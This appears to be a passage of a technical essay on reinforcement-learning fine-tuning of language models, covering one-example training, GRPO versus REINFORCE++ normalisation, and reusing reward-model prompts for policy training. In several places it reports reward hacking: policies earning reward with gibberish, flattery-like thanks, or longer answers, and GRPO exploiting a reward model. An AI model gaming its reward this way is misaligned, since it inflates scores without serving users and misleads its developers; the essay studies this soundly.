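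Training on a single question is risky, though. When Li and colleagues used a geometry question from MATH, the maths score fell from 20.4% to 15.5%. The DNA question has a wrong answer key. By the question's own constants, the thirty bonds need 9.963 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules and two photons carry only 9.939 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the answer should be three, not two. Training on it worked anyway, which is a reason to doubt that it taught the policy much physics.

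### Normalising advantages

A test on thirty questions had a much worse outcome. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, used it to argue that GRPO's way of calculating advantages encourages overfitting. GRPO normalises per prompt, within each group of answers. REINFORCE++ normalises globally, across the answers to all the prompts in a batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(r)}$$

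This leaves out the KL penalty, which REINFORCE++ subtracts from the reward beforehand. A variant for tasks with several answers per prompt subtracts each prompt's own mean, then normalises over the batch.

Suppose a batch has three prompts with four answers each, and the policy gets four answers right on the first prompt, two on the second, and one on the third. In total, 7 of the 12 answers are right, so the mean is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each cell below gives the advantage of a right answer, then that of a wrong one.

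| Rewards | Per prompt (GRPO) | Global (REINFORCE++) | Prompt mean, global spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.85, −1.18 | +1.31, −1.31 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.85, −1.18 | +1.96, −0.65 |

GRPO weights the lone right answer twice as heavily as REINFORCE++ does. If that answer was a lucky guess, the policy will memorise it faster with GRPO. Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's estimate is biased, because each answer's reward affects the standard deviation that divides it. This effect almost disappears when the standard deviation is calculated over a batch of a thousand answers.

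But the arithmetic doesn't clearly favour REINFORCE++ on a small set. REINFORCE++ keeps rewarding right answers to the prompt that the policy has already solved, whereas GRPO gives those answers an advantage of zero. If all three prompts were as hard as the last, both methods would give a right answer an advantage of +1.73.

### Thirty contest questions

The training set was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and the test set was the 2025 edition. With a single attempt per question, GRPO scored 95.0% on the 2024 questions and 0.0% on the 2025 ones, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. Both policies overfitted badly, and the case for global normalisation rests on a difference of 2.5 percentage points on the 2025 questions.

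AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so a score of 2.5% is less than one question and must be an average over repeated attempts. Hu and colleagues don't say how many attempts they used. With four per question, 2.5% would be 3 right answers out of 120. If the two policies were equally good and had three right answers between them, REINFORCE++ would get all three one time in eight. With sixteen attempts per question, 2.5% would be 12 right answers out of 480, which is harder to attribute to chance, although repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence.

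Hu and colleagues also report that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded on 40.0% of questions for REINFORCE++ and 0.4% for GRPO. A difference of twelve questions to none would be much better evidence than the single-attempt scores, but the numbers are odd. GRPO's 0.4% is about an eighth of one question. If both REINFORCE++ scores come from the same sixteen answers per question, 40.0% is the highest rate possible with a single-attempt score of 2.5%, and the policy can reach it only by never solving any question twice.

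The comparison also lacks repeated runs and a score for the untrained model. Without that score, we can't tell whether GRPO destroyed an ability or the model never had it. Wang and colleagues' untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 4.6% on the same exam, more than either policy here, though it may not be the same model. GRPO had also fitted its training questions more closely than REINFORCE++ had when the two were compared, so stopping it at 71% on those questions might have given the same test score as REINFORCE++. The test is good evidence that GRPO can memorise thirty questions, but the 2.5-point gap is almost no evidence about the effect of normalisation.

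The methods differ little when there is more data. When Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-Math model on problems from MATH, REINFORCE++ scored 2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1 point lower on MATH500.

Difficulty is a likely reason GRPO generalised from one problem but not from thirty. The untrained model could already do nearly all of the sail problem, so rewarded answers usually contained sound reasoning. AIME questions are hard for small models, but their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a policy can guess by luck and then memorise. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a small set of hard questions with short answers is riskier than an even smaller set of easy ones.

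### Is it only the Qwen models?

Qwen2.5-Math improves under training that should teach it very little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps with the entropy bonus and no reward raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. Baroian and Berger (2026), in *Prompt Replay*, warn that such effects produce false positives and that researchers shouldn't rely on this model family alone. They had tuned their method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found that the results poorly predicted those on other models.

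Their warning suggests a serious objection, that one-example training may only draw out skills, or correct bad habits, that are peculiar to the Qwen mathematics models. Wang and colleagues accept part of this, since they think their results show that the reasoning ability was already in the base model. Other models may not have enough of that ability to draw out. The table gives MATH500 scores. Rows with a larger set of 1,209 are from Wang and colleagues, who used the sail problem as the one example. The rest are from Li and colleagues, who used the DNA question.

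| Model | Untrained | One example | Larger set | Size of larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 1,209 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 1,209 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 43.6 | 57.2 | 1,209 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.2 | 1,209 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 | About 8,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.8 | 73.2 | 79.8 | About 8,000 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 8.6 | 14.0 | 73.0 | About 8,000 |

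Training on one example matched training on a large set only for the two Qwen mathematics models and for Llama, which neither improved much. The Llama result is ambiguous. A gain of 5 points is small, but 1,209 problems added only 2.4, so a shortage of prompts didn't hold the model back. Training was also unstable, and almost every Llama run began to get worse before step 200.

OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra training on long reasoning texts, is the clearest counterexample. Training on 8,000 problems raised its score by 64 points, so it had plenty to gain, but training on the DNA question alone raised it by only 5. The DNA question also raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, from 0.0% to 28.4%, but guessing would get 25%.

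The objection therefore holds against the headline claim that one example equals a thousand, but it matters less for small sets in general, because a handful of examples often closes most of the gap with the full set. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.0% with sixteen problems, not far below its 57.2% with 1,209. A reasoning model trained to imitate the answers of the larger DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.4% on the six benchmarks before this training, 44.3% after training on one problem, 47.9% with sixteen and 49.1% with 1,209. The single-problem run began to get worse after about 100 steps, while the runs on four and sixteen problems kept improving for longer.

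In their own experiments, Baroian and Berger trained Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a larger set of prompts. They put prompts of medium difficulty back into later batches, up to fifteen times each, with new answers every time. Accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary sampling but ended up about the same, which they attribute to too much reuse. The learning signal from a prompt is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy answers it correctly. This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 100%, so a set of a thousand prompts gets smaller in effect as the policy learns to solve more of them.

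### What carries over to learned rewards

A correct-answer check scores only the final answer. A clear, courteous solution with the wrong number gets 0, while in Wang and colleagues' long runs, pages of gibberish with the right number got 1. Because a reward model scores the whole response, it would probably have marked the gibberish down, but it can also give high scores to thanks and good wishes, as the one in Chatain and colleagues' experiment did. A policy trained on a learned reward can therefore keep raising its score on a small set without doing any of the tasks better.

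Once the policy has solved a prompt, a check also stops giving a signal, except when the policy makes a rare mistake. A learned reward continues to give one because GRPO magnifies even tiny differences in score. Suppose four answers to a cooking question score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, and four answers to a coding question score 0, 1, 2 and 3. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34.

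Plain global normalisation has a different fault here. It gives all four cooking answers, even the worst, an advantage of about +0.7 because they score higher than the coding answers. A reward model trained on pairs has no sound basis for comparing cooking answers with coding answers. Subtracting each prompt's mean and then dividing by the spread of the batch avoids both problems. The cooking answers then get advantages of at most 0.02 in either direction, and the coding answers get up to 1.90. In theory, this variant is the best suited to a learned reward.

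Hu and colleagues compared GRPO with plain REINFORCE++ under a learned reward, using 20,000 prompts and a reward model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, which they take as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. The two policies scored 46.8 and 46.7 on a chat benchmark, so moving further from the starting model brought GRPO no measurable benefit or harm.

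In the one-example experiments, the closest thing to a faulty reward model is a wrong answer key. The true answer to the sail problem is 12.7, but the data set gave 12.8. Training worked about equally well with either answer (73.4% and 74.8% on MATH500, respectively). When the key was 4, an answer the untrained model sometimes produced, the policy learned to give that answer and scored 57.0%. A key far from any answer the model would produce did less damage (64.4%) because the policy never earned the reward.

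Training on larger sets of checked problems can still work when many of the answers are wrong. When Wang and colleagues gave 60% of the 1,209 problems random wrong answers, MATH500 accuracy fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%, and with 90% wrong it was still 67.8%. Random errors have little in common, so they don't teach the policy any single habit. A reward model often makes the same error on every prompt. It may score long answers too highly, for example, and the policy can write long answers to any prompt.

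## Why reward-modelling prompts are reused

A reward model's errors depend partly on its training prompts, so it matters whether the policy then answers the same prompts or different ones. Ivison and colleagues remark that most earlier work took policy prompts either from reward-model training or from a general pool of queries that users might send. This is a passing remark rather than a survey, so it doesn't establish which practice is more common. Published recipes do show that reuse is an ordinary choice and that teams seldom justify it.

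### Recipes that reuse prompts

The clearest examples come from NVIDIA, which has released several datasets of human judgements under the name HelpSteer. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 pairs of answers, using human ratings of each answer. They then ran PPO on the prompts from the same dataset. The run lasted 64 steps of 128 rollouts each, or 8,192 rollouts in all, so it probably ended before the policy had answered every prompt once, and the policy hardly repeated any.

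Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added direct comparisons to that dataset and trained a new reward model on 6,766 of them. They then reused the dataset's prompts to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, once with PPO and once with REINFORCE, which compared each answer's reward with the average for the other three answers to the same prompt. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, the REINFORCE model scored 85.0, up from 55.7 before training. The gain in quality may be smaller than it looks, because a language model judged the answers and such judges can favour longer ones. On another benchmark, the trained model's answers were 27% longer than before. Still, the model improved substantially after training on fewer than 10,000 reused prompts.

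Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are the most explicit about reuse. In the follow-up, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, they trained each policy on the same prompts as its reward model. The reward model and the prompts therefore changed together between runs, so the effect of either one can't be isolated. The multilingual reward model beat the English one on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, by 82.4% to 79.9%. But the policy trained against it scored only 69.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 87.0 for the policy trained against the English one. The multilingual reward model may have been a worse guide in practice, or the gap may come from its policy's prompts, which were fewer, in other languages and, the researchers suspect, easier.

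Partial overlap is common too. About 27% of the policy prompts for Anthropic's 2022 assistant came from the reward model's comparison data. Ivison and colleagues' mixed prompt set for PPO also overlapped with their reward model's training data.

Some recipes leave it unclear whether prompts were reused. *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, by Zhu, Frick and colleagues, describes a 2023 chat model built with Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*, which gives 3.8 million comparisons. The model card lists Nectar as the data for the whole pipeline but doesn't specify which prompts the policy answered. The policy probably answered some of the prompts used to train the reward model, but this is unconfirmed.

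Two newer recipes use preference datasets only as a source of prompts. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes PPO training on 1.25 million prompts, most of them from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison data. These prompts were kept separate from those used in supervised fine-tuning, which is a different matter from whether they had also trained the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, takes its policy prompts from HH-RLHF, ignores the answers and labels for policy training, and uses an existing open reward model for all scoring.

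A team that uses a ready-made reward model can reuse its training prompts by accident, because the training data for public reward models often pools older datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes, for example, that Skywork-Preference includes HelpSteer2. Anyone who trains a policy on HelpSteer2 prompts against a reward model trained on Skywork-Preference is therefore reusing prompts.

### Ready-made prompts

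The simplest reason to reuse the prompts is that they are already available. A public preference dataset usually comes as one file, with a prompt, two answers and a label in each entry. Removing the answers and labels leaves a set of prompts for training the policy.

Teams that want human judgements also have few preference datasets to choose from. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, Lambert puts a smaller labelling contract at about $500,000, with delivery over perhaps six weeks. He adds that many new teams avoid the expense by using AI feedback or an existing reward model. He says the largest recent human preference datasets released for language models are NVIDIA's.

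Preparing prompts takes a lot of work. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the researchers sampled conversations by language, topic and complexity, screened out unsafe ones and limited the context to 2,000 words. Many prompts were the latest turn of a longer conversation, with 3.5 turns of context on average. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in these conversations with replies from models licensed for commercial use. A team that wanted fresh prompts of the same standard would have to repeat this work.

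One of the filters can't be applied to fresh prompts without new labels. The researchers had three to five people judge each pair of answers and dropped the pair if even the three closest judgements were far apart. They reasoned that wide disagreement meant the task was too subjective or some annotators had missed something important. People tend to agree about the answers to the remaining prompts, so a reward model has a better chance of learning their shared preferences.

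Licensing is a weaker reason for reusing prompts than it first appears. Restrictions on preference data often apply to a commercial model's answers or judgements, and policy training uses neither, except for earlier answers within a longer conversation. Openly licensed prompts for general chat are also plentiful. WildChat, the source of about 23,600 entries in HelpSteer3-Preference, contains a million real conversations under an open licence, so it could have supplied a separate policy set many times over.

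### Scarce prompts

Prompts are harder to find in specialised domains. A hospital might have a thousand anonymised questions from patients about one kind of surgery, and no public collection to draw more from. Staff could write more, but invented questions tend to be tidier than real ones, and the people qualified to write them are usually also needed to judge the answers.

Lambert suggests that good prompts are worth paying for. He says that, apart from comparisons, the main uses of human data today are writing prompts for post-training and working on very difficult tasks. Labelling in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding has to be booked weeks ahead. For a team with only a thousand prompts, scarcity is probably the best reason to reuse them, because splitting them between reward modelling and RL would make both sets smaller.

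### Familiar prompts

Developers also expect a reward model to be most accurate on inputs like those it was trained on, and *HelpSteer2* has some evidence for this. Its 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 88.8% on the main part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, slightly ahead of an 8-billion-parameter rival at 87.1%. But on a group of test sets from older preference datasets, the rival scored 74.6% and the *HelpSteer2* model 66.5%. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that rivals had trained on the matching training sets.

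That supports using the same kind of prompt, but it doesn't necessarily support using the same prompts. The rival's advantage appeared on test examples from a familiar source, so a team that can draw new prompts from the source of its reward-modelling prompts should get most of the same benefit.

In *Rufus-Air*, the team tried the HelpSteer3 prompts, which covered more kinds of task than HH-RLHF. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They concluded that the reward model could not reliably score answers to such broad and complex instructions, and they rejected prompts with complicated constraints for the same reason. Ivison and colleagues likewise found that weaker reward models performed poorly on unfamiliar prompts.

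But a prompt's difficulty is easy to confuse with its unfamiliarity. A reward model might misjudge answers to a hard programming question even after training on that question, because it can't spot the bug. Reusing the prompt doesn't help in that case, and may even hurt if the reward model has memorised which answer won. Only experiments with both reused and fresh prompts can test whether it does.

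A smaller advantage of reused prompts is that they already have answers to compare new ones against. In its PPO run, *HelpSteer2* subtracted the mean reward of the dataset's answers from each reward, then divided by the standard deviation of those answers' rewards. A reward of zero therefore meant that the reward model scored an answer about the same as a typical answer in the dataset.

### Fair comparisons with DPO

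Researchers also reuse prompts to compare algorithms fairly. DPO learns only from labelled pairs, so if PPO gets additional prompts and wins, the prompts might be the cause. Ivison and colleagues used the same data for both algorithms when they compared them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also kept the data the same. In its comparison, the best form of DPO scored 52.9 on Arena Hard, PPO 58.6 and REINFORCE 85.0, and extra prompts can't explain any of these differences.

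The methods were not compared on perfectly equal terms, because the reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE started from a model trained on HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, while DPO had only the preference comparisons. The largest gap was also between PPO and REINFORCE, which shared the prompts and the reward model. The researchers suspect that PPO's value model made its training less stable.

A fair comparison between training methods matters in a research paper, but it gives a product team no reason to reuse prompts or to give up unlabelled prompts, which PPO and REINFORCE can use but DPO can't.

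### Gaps in a reused set

People choose prompts for a preference dataset with labelling in mind, so the mix may be poor for training the policy. After PPO on the HelpSteer2 prompts, the score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. The researchers suspected that the dataset had too few multiple-choice questions to keep the policy from drifting. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO on the same dataset raised the score to 63.2%. The best policy in *HelpSteer3-Preference* trailed GPT-4o on data analysis, and the researchers thought a lack of such tasks in the dataset might be the cause.

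If the same prompts are used to train the reward model and the policy, and they omit a subject such as data analysis, the reward model never learns what people want from answers on that subject and the policy is never trained to write them. A separate policy set could include data analysis, but the reward model would be scoring those answers without having seen human judgements of similar ones. Adding the subject to the reward-modelling prompts is the better remedy, whether or not the policy uses the same set.

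### Recipes that separate prompts

*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's software for reproducing the InstructGPT recipe. The software can blend several datasets and split them across supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy training. In the benchmark run, the policy answered about 132,000 queries once each. Splitting the data does little harm at that scale. The experiments measure speed and expense, so they don't show whether using separate data for each stage produced a better assistant.

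AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator for research on RLHF, sets aside an unlabelled split of its instructions for policy training. InstructGPT also had a separate dataset for each stage, which was possible because customers kept sending OpenAI requests. Many of the reward-modelling prompts came from customers too, so even though the policy had its own dataset, the reward model scored answers to requests similar to those it was trained on.

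Using different prompts for reward modelling and RL can mean reusing prompts from supervised fine-tuning instead. *HelpSteer2* also tested an iterative form of DPO on 20,000 prompts that had been used for supervised fine-tuning but not to train the reward model. The policy generated ten answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The resulting model scored 42.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 39.9 after PPO on the reward model's own prompts. The margins of error overlap and the algorithms differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reusing prompts.

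### Splitting a thousand prompts

Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts. It could use 500 for reward modelling, 400 for the policy and 100 for testing, or use all 1,000 for both kinds of training. Comparing only these two options mixes up the disadvantage of separating the training prompts with the disadvantage of holding out a test set. The table therefore adds a third option, which holds out 100 prompts and uses the other 900 for both kinds of training.

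The figures assume that labellers rank four answers to each reward-modelling prompt, which gives six comparisons per prompt, and that the policy produces 320,000 rollouts, as in the earlier example of twenty epochs. The last row is for a skill needed in one of every 200 requests, assuming the prompts are a random sample of requests.

| | 500/400/100 split | All 1,000 twice | 900 twice, 100 held out |
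|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-modelling prompts | 500 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Policy prompts | 400 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Held-out prompts | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Comparisons | 3,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| Rollouts per policy prompt | 800 | 320 | 356 |
| Chance that the skill is missing from at least one training set | 21% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Holding out 100 prompts does little harm and gives the team some way to detect overfitting. Splitting the prompts between the reward model and the policy does more harm, because the policy sees each prompt more than twice as often for the same amount of training, and rare skills are much more likely to be missing from its prompts.

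The 21% is the chance that the skill is missing from at least one of the two sets of prompts. It has an 8% chance of being missing from the 500 reward-modelling prompts and a 13% chance of being missing from the 400 policy prompts, and either absence is a problem. For a skill needed in one request out of a hundred, the chance of at least one absence is only 2.4%. Splitting the prompts therefore does the most damage when the requests are varied, and little when all thousand ask for much the same thing.

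Splitting the prompts between the reward model and the policy before labelling saves money, because only 500 prompts need rankings instead of 900. Splitting them after all 1,000 have been labelled leaves the rankings for the 400 policy prompts unused, although those for the 100 held-out prompts can still be used to test the reward model. A team with a fixed labelling budget could also collect more comparisons on each of its 500 prompts, which would restore the number of comparisons but not the range of requests.

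It is hard to say how much worse a reward model gets when it is trained on 500 prompts instead of 900. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on only the 4,918 science and mathematics entries scored 78.4% on RM-Bench, and one trained on all 40,476 entries scored 78.5%. Training on only the 8,857 programming entries gave 73.5%, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. But 500 is about a tenth of the smallest set in that comparison, and a specialised team may not have a large reward model to start from.

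Teams that can find more prompts don't have to choose between these options. For general chat, a team could label 900 of its prompts and take policy prompts from a public collection such as WildChat. If an existing reward model can judge answers in the domain, the team could instead use that model and train the policy on all 900. The hospital with a thousand surgical questions has neither option if public conversations contain few similar questions and no existing reward model reflects what its surgeons would want. To keep the two sets separate, it would have to train a reward model on about half its questions and a policy on the rest.

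## What reuse does to the reward signal

When a policy trains on the reward model's prompts, the reward model was trained on every prompt but on almost none of the policy's answers. Its labelled answers came from earlier models, usually a few per prompt, while the policy keeps generating new ones. The effect of reuse therefore depends on how well the reward model scores new answers to prompts it was trained on.

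### Old and new prompts, old and new answers

| | Answer in the labelled data | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the labelled data | The reward model's own training comparisons | Rollouts on reused prompts |
| New prompt | Rare, such as a stock refusal that labellers saw under another prompt | Rollouts on fresh prompts |

As policy training proceeds, the reward model has to generalise to new answers and possibly to new prompts (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). If policy training reuses the reward model's training prompts, the reward model only has to generalise to new answers.

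A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that policy training applies the reward model only to the current policy's answers to the policy prompts, so accuracy on a public benchmark may be misleading. A team that reuses prompts has the same problem with its own figures. Training accuracy is measured on old answers, and validation accuracy is usually measured on new prompts. Neither figure measures accuracy on new answers to old prompts, which hardly anyone reports.

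New prompts also vary in how familiar they are to the reward model. If it was trained on one hospital's questions, another question from that hospital is much more familiar than a programming task. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "prompt shift" when test prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts, and "response shift" when only the answers do, for example because the policy has changed. Reusing prompts or drawing new ones from the same source avoids prompt shift, but response shift happens either way.

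### The case for familiar prompts

The main argument for reuse is that the reward model should score answers more accurately on prompts it was trained on. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran the clearest test that separates the effect of prompts from that of answers, in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They took a small open reward model trained on comparisons of English summaries and translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German.

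| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a reward model is 80% confident in each of a hundred comparisons, it should get about 80 of them right.

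Translating the prompts lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, and translating the answers lowered it by 6.6. When LeVine and colleagues replaced words at random instead, accuracy fell less than they expected, even when the prompts were completely random. So this reward model depended much more on familiar answers than on familiar prompts, and reusing prompts doesn't provide familiar answers.

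None of these results compares training prompts with new ones, since all the examples came from a test set. Translation is a far bigger change than moving from one English prompt to another, so if it causes a drop of only 2 points, having trained on the exact prompt may help very little. But this was a small model from 2023 that seems to have made little use of prompts, and a reward model that relies on them more could have a larger drop when they change.

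*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves limits on how much worse a policy can do in general than in training. One error term in those limits grows when the policy's rollouts differ from the data that trained the reward model. Reusing prompts should reduce that term because the prompts then match, but the policy's answers still become less like the ones in that data as the policy changes.

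Full training runs also provide some evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, all starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and using prompts from Tülu 3's preference data, so reward models trained on that data were scoring answers to reused prompts. The best policy averaged above 60.3 on nine benchmarks, up from 54.1 before PPO. With a reward model trained only on Skywork's preference data, performance dropped significantly. This fits the argument for reuse, but the Skywork data had different answers and labels as well as different prompts, so the prompts may not be the cause.

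A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. In the same experiments, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results after PPO. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies and that very accurate ones encouraged overfitting. Those policies were T5 models, which are old and mostly small, so I don't expect the finding to hold everywhere. Still, a gain of a point or two in accuracy on prompts the reward model was trained on could easily make no difference to the policy.

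### What the reward model may have memorised

The argument against reuse is that the reward model may have overfit to its training prompts. Suppose labellers ranked four answers to the Lisbon question from the earlier example, and the best answer was the only one that mentioned tram 28. The reward model can fit all three comparisons with that answer by learning to add a point for mentioning tram 28 in answers to this question. A new answer that mentions the tram then gets the point even if it sends the traveller to a museum on a day when the museum is closed.

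Having trained on the prompt could also help the reward model. If labellers preferred the cheaper itineraries because the question mentioned a tight budget, the model may have learned something true about what this traveller wanted. But with only four labelled answers, it has little evidence to distinguish a real preference from a coincidence.

Reusing prompts can make wrong labels more harmful. On a new prompt, the reward model has to rely on patterns that held across many comparisons, so one wrong label has little influence. But the reward model may have memorised that label for the prompt where it occurred, and reuse means the policy trains on that same prompt.

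The pairwise loss encourages this kind of memorisation. Widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, from 0.13 at 2 points to 0.007 at 5 points. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, say that this loss gives such a strong signal that a capable language model tends to overfit. They use label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, and show that for one pair it amounts to

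$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and ε is the amount of smoothing. With their setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when Δ is about 2.2, so training no longer favours an ever larger gap. This limits how strongly the reward model can reward tram 28, though it could still learn to reward it.

Wang and colleagues also compared a standard reward model with a generative one, which reads two answers together and predicts a token naming the better one. The standard model did better on test comparisons from the same collection as its training data, while the generative model did better on RewardBench, whose data came from elsewhere. Standard reward models may therefore benefit more from familiar kinds of prompts. However, the test comparisons were not in the training data, so these results provide little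 evidence about reusing the exact prompts.

Memorisation would also make the reward model look better than it is. It might rank 90% of answer pairs correctly on its training prompts and 70% on new ones, and a team that checked only the training prompts would trust it too much. The lower figure matters less during policy training if the policy never answers new prompts, but it matters when the team uses the reward model to test the policy on held-out prompts.

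Reusing prompts also means giving up the chance to learn from new unlabelled ones, which *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes as a significant advantage of RLHF. But the paper calls reliable scoring of unseen data an open problem, so some teams might prefer to reuse prompts.

It is unclear how much reward models memorise in practice. They are usually trained for a single epoch as a precaution, but Malik and colleagues found that more can help. Eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two epochs, and several that had trained for more than one worked well in PPO. Reward models trained only on Skywork data did badly in PPO, so the successful ones had presumably trained on the prompts that the policy then answered. A second epoch of reward modelling therefore doesn't seem to make reuse harmful when the dataset is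 large. With a thousand prompts, the reward model has fewer general patterns to learn from and could memorise more.

### The MuseD experiment

The most direct comparison of reused and fresh prompts comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*. They wrote a program called MuseD that generates logic puzzles with known solutions. It starts from a conclusion such as "All ALPHA are BETA" and repeatedly splits a statement into two premises that imply it. Most of the terms are Greek letters or invented words, so a model can't guess the answer from common sense. The program can also score a solution on whether it reaches the right conclusion and how much of the necessary reasoning it completes.

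The researchers used these scores to label about 15,000 pairs of answers to 6,587 puzzles. They trained a reward model on those pairs together with about 270,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This gave them a learned reward even though a program had labelled the puzzles. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct using PPO for one epoch, and varied the puzzles that the policy answered:

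- In the reused run, the policy answered the same 6,587 puzzles that had trained the reward model.
- In the enlarged run, they generated more puzzles to bring the total to 20,000.
- In the replaced run, they sampled 6,587 puzzles from those 20,000.
- In the sorted run, the policy answered the reused puzzles from easiest to hardest.

The policy also answered UltraFeedback prompts, which the reward model had trained on, so only the puzzles changed. The table gives scores out of 100 on 2,000 new MuseD puzzles and on five public tests of logical reasoning.

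| Test | Reused | Replaced | Enlarged | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuseD, right conclusion | 69.8 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 68.6 |
| MuseD, reasoning completed | 43.8 | 43.1 | 49.9 | 45.9 |
| ProntoQA | 86.8 | 81.8 | 67.2 | 76.2 |
| ProofWriter | 45.7 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 47.2 |
| LogicalDeduction | 48.3 | 39.3 | 32.0 | 40.7 |
| FOLIO | 45.1 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 |
| AR-LSAT | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| Average of the five public tests | 49.1 | 47.8 | 42.3 | 45.9 |

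Reused puzzles did slightly better than replacements on MuseD and on the public average. Replacements did better on ProofWriter and FOLIO. They also did better on AR-LSAT, but by less than a point, and every score on that test is close to the 20% that guessing would give. On nine tests of general ability, the averages were 54.8 for reused puzzles and 54.9 for replacements.

Li and colleagues conclude that reuse generally works better, but their evidence is thin. They report no repeated runs or error bars. The difference on MuseD is 43 puzzles out of 2,000, or 2.2 percentage points. Chance could easily explain it, since the standard error of such a difference is about 1.5 points even if we ignore variation between training runs. Sorting the same puzzles by difficulty lowered the public average by 3.1 points, while replacing them lowered it by 1.2. If the order of the prompts matters that much,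 a 1.2-point difference between single runs is hard to interpret.

The replacement set may also have contained many of the original puzzles. If the researchers sampled at random from all 20,000, about 2,200 of the 6,587 replacements had been used to train the reward model. That overlap would have hidden part of any real difference, and the shortfall with an entirely new set might have been about 50% larger. The experiment could therefore understate the advantage of reuse, or show an advantage that doesn't exist.

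They suggest that the reward model scores answers more accurately on its training prompts. They could easily have tested this, since their program can judge any answer, but they report the reward model's accuracy only on new puzzles. On those, it was 79.4% for comparisons of the same type.

The enlarged run gives stronger evidence about new prompts. Its 6-point gain on MuseD is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which puzzles were tested. The reward model evidently scored answers to unfamiliar puzzles well enough for the policy to learn from them. However, one epoch on 20,000 puzzles also involves about three times as much training on puzzles as one epoch on 6,587. A run of three epochs on the original set would have shown whether the policy needed new puzzles or just more training.

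Enlarging the set lowered the public average by almost 7 points. The researchers blame overfitting to MuseD, caused by too high a proportion of puzzles. That is plausible but fits the individual scores poorly, because the largest losses were on ProntoQA and LogicalDeduction, which they describe as most like MuseD, while FOLIO improved. They also suggest that the reused run did worse than the replaced run on FOLIO and ProofWriter because it overfitted to MuseD's format. If overfitting to that format hurts performance on less similar tests, it is strange that the enlarged run lost most on the similar ones.

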